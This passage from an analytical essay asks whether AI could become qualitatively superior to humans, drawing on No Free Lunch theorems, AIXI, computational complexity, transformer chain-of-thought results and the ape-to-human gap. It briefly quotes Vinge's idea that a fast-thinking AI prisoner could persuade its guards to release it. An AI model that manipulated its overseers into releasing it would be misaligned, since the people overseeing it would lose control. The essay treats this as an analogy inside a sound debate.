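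Wolpert and Macready's result is therefore compatible with Legg and Hutter's. As *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains, weighting all problems equally puts nearly all the weight on problems that are close to random, while weighting them by program length favours problems with some structure. Wolpert replies that anyone who weights by program length has simply assumed that simpler problems are more likely. That is true, but everyone who learns from experience has to make some such assumption.

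### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, since a program may be short in one programming language and long in another. Switching machines changes the complexity by at most the length of a translator program. This hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a translator of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

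Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed that for any policy a computer can carry out, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They also showed that an AIXI designed for one machine can get almost the lowest possible score on another. In the left-right example, suppose the environment where left leads to heaven has 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that starts by going left will score more than 0.999, however badly it does everywhere else, and any agent that starts by going right will score less than 0.001. If the mirrored environment has that weight instead, the ranking is reversed.

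The wrong weights can also make AIXI itself behave stupidly. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", which puts a lot of weight on an environment that seems normal while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI then sticks to that policy unless its expected rewards fall close to zero, so it never finds out whether the threat was real. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will keep following it, even though random guessing would get about half the bits right.

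Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose, but it's hard to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, and found that this gives no stable set of weights. Someone could require a short translator to a standard machine, but they would still have to choose the standard. These results mean that preferring one machine needs an argument from outside the theory, though they don't make all machines equally reasonable.

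Leike and Hutter found only one standard of optimality that is neither trivial nor dependent on the machine. An agent meets it if, averaged over time, its prospects approach the best possible from its current situation. AIXI doesn't always meet it, but an agent called BayesExp does by exploring far more, even when it knows that an action is very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by getting itself into a "hell" where every action is equally good.

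### Tasks that people care about

To narrow the list, Genewein and colleagues suggest counting only tasks "of current and future human interest", but they warn that a strict cut-off would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A softer version keeps all the tasks but gives more weight to the ones people care about, which could mean choosing a different reference machine. They say the practical solution may be to train a system on as much data as possible from interesting sources. The weights would then depend largely on what people have recorded.

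Narrowing the list makes dominance possible again because it removes most buddy environments. A door that opens only for one person's fingerprint is a real-life buddy environment, but few people would count opening it as a mental task. A calculator plausibly dominates a person doing long multiplication by hand, since nobody is interested in sums that reward wrong answers. But people's interests differ and change, so even the narrower list isn't neutral.

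### Does superintelligence need a free lunch?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that believers in superintelligence hope for a free lunch. In an essay first published in 2017, for his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he contrasts two views of intelligence. On the "deistic" view, intelligence is a scale from rocks to something like a god, and he thinks the Legg-Hutter score fits this view. On the "evolutionary" view, which he prefers, each intelligence is adapted to its own small part of the space of problems.

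Hoel recognises that the theorems ignore how likely each problem is, so he relies on a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that getting better at some problems makes a system worse at others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other in every environment. Such an organism would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He argues that it couldn't exist, even though it is easy to define. He also cites work by Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games, and argues that specialists would outcompete any generalist.

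This is a good argument against an agent that is best at everything. But a superintelligence only has to greatly exceed *humans* in virtually all domains, and it could do that while losing to a specialist program in each of them. In a comment below the essay, a reader points out that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader adds that the speed of light limits how fast anything can travel, but doesn't prevent machines from being much faster than people. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when a design is already as good as its resources allow, and humans may be a long way from that point.

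The comparison with organisms is also weaker for software, because a program can load different skills for different jobs, while an organism can't switch between being a bacterium and an orca. Hoel has since added a note to the essay accepting that single agents now do very well across multiple tasks, without the switching between modules that he had described. He now expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

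Believers in superintelligence do assume a free lunch in Wolpert's sense, because they think some methods are better than others in the actual world. But so does anyone who thinks that people plan better than lizards, or that experiments are better than guesswork. Hoel needs evidence that the trade-offs become severe at around the human level, and the theorems don't provide it.

### Which kinds of "unrivalled" are possible?

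If "unrivalled" means dominating every rival, it is mathematically impossible over all computable tasks, because no agent, not even AIXI, dominates any other across all of them. Dominance is possible over a narrower list of tasks, but whether it happens depends on the systems and the list.

The linear model doesn't get much support either. The Legg-Hutter score ranks all agents on a single line, but their order can change with the choice of reference machine. These theorems also don't show who would win a contest, where opponents react to each other.

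An agent can have the best weighted average score even over all computable tasks. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of such measures, with any non-negative weights, and the Legg-Hutter score is the standard example. To be useful, the weights must favour worlds with patterns that an agent can learn, since otherwise every agent may get the same score. Choosing the weights also means deciding whose tasks count and by how much.

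No real machine could have the best possible average, at least on the Legg-Hutter score. Leike and Hutter point out that no computable policy reaches AIXI's score, although some come arbitrarily close, for example by storing AIXI's first moves in an enormous table. So for any machine, even a superintelligence that outscores every existing system, there is a possible machine with a higher score.

The weights matter less when the leader's losses are small. With 100 choices, the learner loses to "always right" by one point when right earns points, and beats it by 100 when left does. So "always right" has the better average only if the environment where left earns points has less than about 1% of the weight.

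## What would make a gain in intelligence qualitative?

For any machine, there is a possible machine with a higher Legg-Hutter score. The better machine might use the same methods with more computing power, or it might have something the first lacks. Bostrom thinks an AI could surpass people by having something they lack, and he argues mainly by analogy with animals and unusual human brains. Computer science has exact examples of such gains, which make it easier to see when more computing power can make up for a worse design.

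### Talents that nobody has

According to *Superintelligence 5*, one of Bostrom's analogies for a qualitative gain in intelligence is the difference between humans and other animals. He doesn't think speed explains that difference, although researchers disagree about how much changed between apes and humans.

The other analogy is with people who lack one particular mental ability. Someone with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum a simple tune, but may otherwise be normal. Other people have equally specific difficulties with social understanding. Bostrom infers that these abilities need specialised brain circuits, and that general intelligence isn't enough to produce them.

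If some talents depend on specialised brain circuits, there may be useful talents that no human has the circuits for. People can see at a glance that a cup is behind a jug, which takes a lot of processing, but they have to work through a computer program line by line. An AI could have dedicated software for subjects where we rely on slow general reasoning. It might spot a fault in a million lines of code as easily as we see where the cup is. Bostrom speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because human brains are badly suited to it.

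The deficits are good evidence for specialised circuits, but they don't show that any of these missing talents is possible. People who lack an ability can often do the same task in another, slower way. A person who can't recognise faces, for example, may identify friends by their voices and clothes. If people can work around the missing talents in the same way, they could match the AI given enough time, and the gain would be qualitative only in the practical sense. Philosophy may also progress slowly for reasons other than a missing talent, such as a lack of the scientific knowledge that the answers depend on.

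In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge calls a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". He thinks even this would be dangerous, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards could probably persuade them to release it. But he expects "strong superhumanity" to be profoundly different. He wonders whether a dog whose mind was enormously sped up would gain any human-like insight from "a thousand years of doggy living".

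Vinge expects readers to find it obvious that the answer is no, and he doesn't argue for it. He adds in brackets that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it at high speed. On this view, the wiring determines what extra speed can achieve. We can't tell from the example which change to the dog would be enough, or whether humans are in a similar position.

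### Matching brackets

Both questions have exact answers for a machine as simple as one that checks brackets. In a correct string, each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open, so ({}) is correct and ({)} is not. A finite-state machine reads the string one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in.

Such a machine fails if the brackets are nested too deeply. Suppose it has seven states and reads seven opening brackets in a row. Counting the start, it must be in the same state at two of eight moments. If it is in the same state after three brackets as after seven, it will give the same answer in both cases when three closing brackets follow, although the first string is then balanced and the second still has four open brackets.

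Adding states raises the limit but doesn't remove it. With one type of bracket, each extra state allows one more level of nesting. With two types, the machine also has to track the order in which the brackets opened, so each extra level doubles the number of states needed.

A stack, which is a pile of notes, removes the limit. For each opening bracket, the machine puts a note of its type on top of the pile. At each closing bracket, it takes off the top note and checks that the types match. The string is correct if every closing bracket matches and the pile is empty at the end.

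| Depth of nesting | States, one type of bracket | States, two types | Notes on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 12 | 2,048 | 10 |
| 20 | 22 | about 2.1 million | 20 |
| 100 | 102 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

A real stack eventually runs out of room too, but the same program works at every depth, and the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the depth. Whether the stack is a qualitative gain depends on the task. For matching brackets at *any* depth, it is qualitative in the strict sense, because no fixed number of states is enough. For two types of bracket at a depth of 100, it is qualitative in the practical sense if the designer would otherwise have to write separate rules for each state, because nobody could do that for 10³⁰ states. Ordinary memory can represent that many states in 13 bytes, so the stack's contribution is a short set of rules that covers them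 all. At a depth of three, sixteen states are enough and the stack hardly helps.

### Searching through combinations

Suppose a room has *n* lamps and *n* switches, and each switch reverses some of the lamps. The puzzle is to find a set of switches that turns every lamp off. A simple system might try all 2ⁿ combinations. Each extra switch doubles that number, so ten more switches multiply it by 1,024. If the system also becomes a thousand times faster, the larger search takes it about as long as the original one did.

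Another system might write an equation for each lamp and eliminate the unknowns, as in school algebra. This takes roughly *n*³ steps, so it is a polynomial-time method, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

| Steps available | Largest puzzle, trying every combination | Largest puzzle, using algebra |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 49 switches | 100,000 switches |
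| A thousand times more | 59 switches | 1 million switches |
| A million times more | 69 switches | 10 million switches |

Trying every combination in the puzzle with 100,000 switches would take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with about 30,000 digits, and no hardware anyone could build would be enough. Speed becomes much more valuable once a system has the better method, as in Vinge's example of the rewired dog. A thousandfold speed-up then lets the system handle 900,000 more switches, instead of the ten more it would gain by trying every combination.

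Such a method may not always exist. If the puzzle asks for the *smallest* set of switches that works, it becomes NP-hard, like many problems in scheduling and design. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. If they are right, a superintelligence couldn't find one either.

These beliefs are unproven, however. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve one standard NP-hard problem must grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced "candidate refutations" of this hypothesis in 2026. If one is correct, much larger cases might become feasible to solve, although that alone wouldn't provide a polynomial-time method.

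Approximate methods can also be good enough. Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess, because the search would be far too large, but programs already play extremely well by approximation. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it, they say. So large gains may be possible even on problems with no fast exact solution, but it's hard to know in advance which ones.

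### Levels that no multiple can reach

Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property. If you add any positive number to itself enough times, the total will exceed any other number you choose. Enough one-centimetre steps, for example, will cover any distance. Some orderings lack this property. In a dictionary, "b" comes after "az", "azz" and "azzz", however many z's you add. If intelligence had levels that were ordered like the first letters of words, no multiple of a lower level would reach a higher one.

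*The Archimedean trap* (Samuel Alexander, 2020) extends this idea to things that cannot be added together, such as songs or minds. The extension requires only a sense in which some are "significantly" less than others. An ordering is non-Archimedean if it contains an endless series in which each member is significantly above the one before, and also contains something significantly above every member of the series.

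Alexander proves that ordinary numbers can't accurately measure such an ordering. If every significant step is worth at least one point, the scores in the series grow without limit and eventually pass the score of the thing that should rank above them all. The scores could instead rise by ever smaller amounts, as in ½, ¾ and ⅞, with 1 for the thing at the top. That keeps the order right, but it makes the later steps look negligible when they are as significant as the earlier ones. A plateau in test scores could therefore be an effect of the scale.

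Using a very large number for the higher level doesn't always work either. In one of Alexander's examples, a red button always gives one point, while a blue button gives an infinite reward on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, with nothing in between. If a programmer replaces the infinite reward with a million points, the agent will eventually have to press the blue button more than a million times for the next reward. It will then wrongly switch to the red one.

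The running times of algorithms are an example of a non-Archimedean ordering. *n*² grows faster than *n*, *n*³ grows faster than *n*², and 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. But *n*¹⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ for every *n* from 2 to 58. Even when two methods are on different levels in this sense, the one with the worse growth rate can be faster on every problem anyone needs to solve.

Alexander says only that it is "plausible" that the intelligence of AIs is non-Archimedean. If it is, any score that uses ordinary numbers, including the Legg-Hutter score, must misrepresent some differences between them. He has proposed measuring certain agents with ordinals, which are numbers that continue past infinity. This model describes a qualitative gap precisely, but nobody has found a series of minds ordered this way, so the gap may not exist.

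### Language models with and without written steps

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer processes its whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. It can answer straight away, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back. Mathematicians can prove some things about what a transformer can compute in each case.

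A finite-state machine with 120 states can keep track of five cups in a row as they are rearranged, however long the list of instructions, because there are only 120 possible arrangements. A transformer that answers straight away probably can't, because it has the same number of layers for a million instructions as for ten. If it writes down the new arrangement after each instruction, it only has to work out one move at a time.

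In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it can write. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a type of highly parallel circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and nobody has found a problem where it helps |
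| About *n* | Imitate any finite-state machine |
| About *n*² | Tell whether there is a route between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that have a polynomial-time method |

Without written steps, extra time does not help the transformer, because running it again, or running a thousand copies side by side, would only repeat the same calculation. The ability to write steps and read them back is therefore a gain that extra running time could not replace. Once the transformer has this ability, each further step adds only time and memory.

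The machines don't fall into a neat order from weaker to stronger. In a single pass, a transformer can compare the total number of opening and closing brackets, which no finite-state machine can do for strings of every length. But a finite-state machine can follow the cups, which a transformer probably can't do in a single pass.

The conclusion that a single pass can't handle the cups depends on two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, being different, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs of what transformers *can* do assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that selects which parts of the input to use) and a slightly modified design. They show that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training would find them. A very long chain of thought could also require far too much computation to be practical.

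Later work has changed some of these assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), which uses the rearrangement of five objects as an example, finds that about *n* steps are enough to imitate any finite-state machine. It also finds that, with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can compute anything that polynomial-size circuits can, which includes every problem solvable in polynomial time.

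Merrill and Sabharwal have since studied transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, in a 2025 paper that *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) cites. In the cups example, a few more layers could make a big difference because a network can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of following them in order. A million instructions take 20 rounds and a billion take 30, so a network with enough layers for 30 rounds could follow any list that people are likely to give it. A gap that is strict for inputs of unlimited length may therefore hardly matter in practice. But nobody knows how to combine steps this way for the hardest problems in the last row of the table, where each step seems to depend on the one before.

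### When assumptions become limits

Genewein and colleagues argue that continued progress in AI will need qualitative innovations as well as more computing power. Brute-force search soon requires too much computation, so developers either build in assumptions that rule out most possibilities or make them less likely, or train a model on broad data from which it can learn such assumptions. This makes learning much more efficient, but it usually limits how good the system can become across a wide range of tasks. If the assumptions are too restrictive, no amount of computing power will overcome them.

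For example, suppose a program has to learn how 20 switches control a lamp. The switches can be set in about a million ways. If the program assumes nothing, it has to test every setting, because it can't infer the result of one test from the others. If it assumes that just one switch controls the lamp, only 40 rules are possible (each switch could turn the lamp on when it is up or when it is down), and six well-chosen tests will find the right one.

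But perhaps the lamp is on when exactly one of two particular switches is up, as with some staircase lights. The program will then never find the rule, however fast it runs and however many tests it does. A program that also considers pairs of switches could find the rule with a few dozen well-chosen tests. It works from a better assumption about the rule, and needs far fewer tests than a program that assumes nothing.

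According to Genewein and colleagues, present-day models show a similar pattern when they spend more computing power on a question. Their answers improve at first, but the gains level off fairly quickly. A more speculative example is the "abstraction barrier", co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that AIs trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form really new concepts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. But this is a thought experiment, and scientists before Newton lacked the same concepts. Their successors took more than two hundred years and many experiments to reach general relativity.

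The argument about assumptions is convincing for any system that can't change its own assumptions. But it doesn't show where the limit is, which could be far above human level, or whether large groups of AIs could get past the limits of their individual members. The innovations don't have to be dramatic either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. AIs might also find the next improvements themselves.

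### Is "qualitative" just a label?

Some of Bostrom's readers suspect that a "qualitative" improvement is one that nobody has learned to measure. Engineers can state a computer's speed and memory in numbers, but they have no simple number for how well it understands language, so people call improvements in understanding qualitative. One reader listed the invention of zero, calculus and Newton's method for approximating functions as gains in quality, but wasn't sure what to call Newton's method running on a computer.

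The bracket and search models still hold against this objection, because we can count all their states, levels of nesting and steps, and the gap remains. They also show how to classify Newton's method, which was a qualitative gain in the practical sense if the work would have been impractical without it. Running the method on a faster computer is a quantitative gain.

The non-Archimedean model is sound as mathematics, but as a claim about minds it is still open to the objection, because nobody has shown which differences between minds are "significant". A weaker form of the objection applies to all three models. A qualitative gain is often hard to recognise before it happens, because someone who knew of a better method could already be using it.

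### Is it only better equipment?

Another objection is that AI may become far more capable than people without having a new kind of intelligence, just as a crane can lift much more than a person without doing a different kind of task. On this view, AIs will do the same kinds of thinking as we do, but with faster processors, larger memories and many copies that can share what they learn.

Many of the advantages that Bostrom lists for digital minds are equipment. *Superintelligence 5* mentions components ten million times faster than neurons, for example. But in the search model, that speed-up alone lets a system that tries every combination handle only about 23 more switches in the same time. The algebra does vastly better on the original hardware, so its advantage can't come from equipment. If a future AI finds methods like this where people know of none, "better equipment" will be a poor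 description of its advantage.

The bracket model shows that equipment can make a qualitative difference to a simple machine, but it gives no example of anything humans lack. A stack is a way of organising memory, so it is partly equipment, and people already have an equivalent. Anyone with a pencil and enough paper can match brackets at any depth.

The non-Archimedean model would answer the objection if there were minds whose abilities no multiple of ours could match. But the gap can't be in what is computable, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation. It could still be in how fast the work grows as problems get larger, which is how trying every combination differs from using algebra. In that case, the non-Archimedean model supports the same conclusion as the search model. Of the three models, only the search model withstands both objections as an account of what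 an AI could have that people lack.

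## Was the step from apes to humans one of kind or of degree?

Computer scientists can prove that one method outperforms another, but nobody has such proofs about whole minds. The human mind is the only one known to have far surpassed all others. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago. Since then, humans have travelled to the moon, while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. People who expect superintelligence often treat this history as a preview of how far a better mind could surpass us, while those who expect smoother progress see reasons in it why the same thing might not happen again.

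Charles Darwin called the mental difference between humans and animals "one of degree and not of kind", but he also described it as "enormous" in a passage quoted by Penn (2011) in *why are we so odd?!*. The dispute is therefore about whether humans have some mental ability that apes lack altogether, or just much more of what apes have.

### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. They argue that other animals learn very well from what they perceive but don't reinterpret it in this abstract way.

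Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one test, an animal that sees two identical objects, AA, has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If it sees EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Apes have passed, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger displays. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could succeed without any concept of sameness, by picking the display that looks about as varied as the sample.

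An experiment from 2001 supports them. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains why. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and identical icons have none, however many there are, so an animal that relies on variety will find it hard to tell two different icons from identical ones.

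This clever result comes from only two baboons, and it leaves open why they lack the concept. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might develop more advanced relational thought if they had the right experiences first. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether the difference comes from external symbol systems. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, report that chimpanzees compare relations better once they have learned tokens for "same" and "different". Children under four also tend to need such labels. If a token can make up for part of what is missing, the ape's brain was closer to having the ability than its earlier failures suggested, although humans had to invent the token.

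Penn and colleagues' claim is less absolute than it sounds. They say that human and animal minds differ in "the degree to which" they can approximate a physical symbol system, which is roughly a machine that handles symbols according to their roles in a structure rather than their appearance. They also accept that there are no unbridgeable gaps in evolution.

### Sentences inside sentences

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, propose a narrower difference, that humans share most of the mechanisms of language with other animals and only recursion is uniquely human. Recursion lets a speaker build an expression and then use it as part of a larger one. "It is raining" can become "Mary thinks that it is raining", which can become "John doubts that Mary thinks that it is raining". There is no longest sentence, because a speaker can always put a sentence inside another.

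This looks like a qualitative gain in the strict sense, like the stack that matches brackets at any depth. But people reach a limit very soon. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which is grammatical and has only two levels of nesting but is very hard to follow. Hauser and colleagues attribute such failures to working memory, which they treat as separate from recursion. The distinction is reasonable, since someone with a pencil can work the sentence out. It also means everyday speech is poor evidence for an unlimited ability, because a machine with a few fixed states could handle two levels.

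Some animals seem able to learn nested patterns. In one study that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, macaques, American children, and adults from the United States and the Amazon all learned sequences of symbols. The people tended to extend them in a nested way, but the macaques did so only after extra training. Crows and their relatives have since done at least as well as macaques. Parker, in *Evolving the Narrow Language Faculty*, objects that recursion isn't unique to language or to humans, and that language has other unique properties that don't depend on recursion.

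Hauser and colleagues also help the other side by pointing out that a qualitative gap between two *living* species could have evolved gradually. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) goes further and attributes the apparent break to the extinction of all the closely related hominids. If they were still alive, we might see a gradual progression from apes to humans.

### A scaled-up primate brain

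The strongest evidence for a difference of degree comes from neuron counts. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around three times as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Herculano-Houzel (2012) argues in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* that it is otherwise what one would expect of a primate brain that size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that humans don't even have the highest ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere in the brain.

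The total number of neurons can't be all that matters. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of specialised demands on sensation and movement, and only about 6 billion were in the rest of the brain. Humans have about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex alone, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

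A larger brain may not require much genetic change. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, with extra rounds of cell division early in development, could account for much of the increase in size. If each round doubles the pool of cells that later produce neurons, two more rounds would be enough to triple the final number of neurons.

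However, cell counts don't show how the neurons connect. Two chips with the same number of transistors can have different functions. Anyone who argues that a difference of degree is enough has to explain how more of the same tissue could produce analogies and grammar.

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that humans can store more information and pass it between different parts of the mind faster, and that this general increase is enough to explain the step from apes to humans. Some of their evidence comes from tasks with no social or linguistic content. In one, an animal has to tip over the odd one out of three wooden objects to find food. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took an average of 203, and six-year-olds took 96.

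More memory can also make new rules learnable. A learner who can hold only three items may see AB or ABA, but will never notice the repetition in ABAB. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms, so a mind with room for three can't represent it. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that children become able to hold four items between the ages of three and five, and that other primates typically don't. If they are right, a small increase in memory would make analogy, complex grammar and much else possible at about the same time.

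They also cite a theorem that a computer whose memory is smaller than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the input, can do no more than a finite-state machine. But the theorem concerns memory that grows with the input, while a brain with three times as many neurons still has a fixed amount. The four-item example is more convincing because it applies to memories of a fixed size.

### Toddlers and apes

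If humans just have more capacity than apes, they should be better at everything. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks were about space, quantities and causes. The social tasks were about learning from others, communicating and understanding what someone sees or intends. The table gives the proportion of correct responses, with two example tasks from each group.

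| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| **All social tasks** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Understanding a failed attempt | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) take this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more computing power, because that would have given the children a similar lead on both kinds of task.

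The averages depend heavily on two tasks, though. About two thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from copying a demonstrated solution, which each participant tried only three times. The tie on the physical tasks depends partly on the stick task, which each participant tried once. Without it, the children would lead by about 0.73 to 0.67. Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children were better at the causal tasks that didn't involve using a tool, and they concede that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

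The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so their tie with toddlers doesn't clearly count against a general human advantage. If the important change comes between three and five, as Cantlon and Piantadosi think, this experiment tested the children just before it. They also argue that learning by watching needs more capacity than learning alone, because the learner can't set the pace. That could explain why the children's lead appears first on social tasks, but they are fitting their theory to a pattern that Herrmann and colleagues' hypothesis predicts directly.

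### Knowledge that accumulates

The largest gap is in copying a solution, which is also the task that matters most on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich thinks human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) contrasts this with "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities". No individual, however clever, could invent vaccines or airliners from scratch.

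A toy calculation shows how much copying can matter. Suppose a group invents ten techniques each generation, and its children learn a fraction *r* of what the group already knew. In the long run the group will have 10/(1 − *r*) techniques, which is 20 if the children learn half, 100 if they learn 90% and 1,000 if they learn 99%. With perfect copying the number grows without limit, even though the group still invents only ten techniques each generation.

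There can also be a sharp threshold. Suppose the children learn 90%, and every hundred existing techniques lead to nine more, on top of the usual ten. The total still levels off at 1,000, but if every hundred lead to eleven, it grows without limit. A slight improvement in learning or inventing can therefore separate a species with a fixed set of techniques from one whose knowledge keeps growing.

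Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes don't acquire it when people offer it to them. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project in which a child and a bonobo learned to use a symbol keyboard from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much longer sentences than it produced, but something about its brain kept it from catching up with the child. Culture may have multiplied an originally modest difference between brains.

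### Would it happen again with AI?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a "qualitative gap" like the one between humans and chimpanzees could open up between AI and us. They accept that intelligence has bottlenecks and plateaus, but see no reason these should stop AI close to the human level. However, the gap between humans and chimpanzees doesn't show that there is another threshold of the same kind above humans.

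It also doesn't show how often growth produces such a gap. A macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons, and an orangutan has about 29 billion, roughly a third of the human number. Orangutans therefore exceed macaques by a larger factor than humans exceed orangutans, yet orangutans didn't develop science. Tripling the number of neurons may have dramatic effects only when it carries a species past a threshold, and we have seen that happen once.

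In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument from chimpanzees. He pointed out that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. Fairly simple changes might therefore have made them much better at all three, and when our ancestors acquired such changes, the effect was enormous. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on the abilities that make a system useful. They will tend to find the easy improvements early, so a sudden jump of this kind need not happen again.

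This is a good reason not to expect an equally sudden change, if developers are optimising for the abilities that turn out to matter. But they mostly optimise for what they can measure, so an ability that nobody measures could lag behind and then improve quickly. Christiano's reply also concerns the speed of the change more than its eventual size, and a gap that opens gradually can end up just as wide.

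If Henrich is right, AI systems have already had much of the benefit that culture gave our ancestors, because developers train them on a vast amount of human writing. A second jump would need another source, such as AIs that share their discoveries much better than people do.

The human case makes it plausible that changes of degree in neurons, memory and copying can produce a change of kind in what a species achieves. Chimpanzees couldn't give themselves more neurons, so a difference in capacity was enough to leave them behind for good. An AI company that falls behind can build a larger network. But if Penn and colleagues are right that humans also represent the world differently, a larger network might not help a company whose AI lacks the equivalent of that difference.

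## Could a machine have thoughts that no human could follow?

No amount of teaching will get a chimpanzee to understand prime numbers. If the step from apes to humans was a change in kind, a machine might take another such step and have ideas that no human could follow. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the physicist David Deutsch both doubt this, because they think humans have already crossed the last such threshold.

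### Universal computers and universal explainers

In 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations, Alan Turing modelled computation on what such a person could do with paper, a pencil and a fixed set of rules. He showed that one machine that follows this model can imitate any other if it receives the other's rules as input, and nobody has since found a device that can compute anything more. So a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation that an AI can.

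Aaronson applied this to superintelligence in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that much of what people predict about superintelligence is physically possible, but he did not accept that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, there should be machines as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite-state machines, and there are none. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, although some are slower. We could still follow a mind that thought ten thousand times faster than ours, but one day of its thinking would take us about 27 years.

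Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), because it covers understanding as well as computing. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. Some explanations may need more speed or memory than a brain has, but he thinks tools can supply both. He regards the claim that there are things we couldn't understand even with such tools as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

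Turing's result shows that people can carry out the steps of any computation. That isn't the same as understanding what the steps achieve, so the result doesn't prove Deutsch's claim.

### Following the steps

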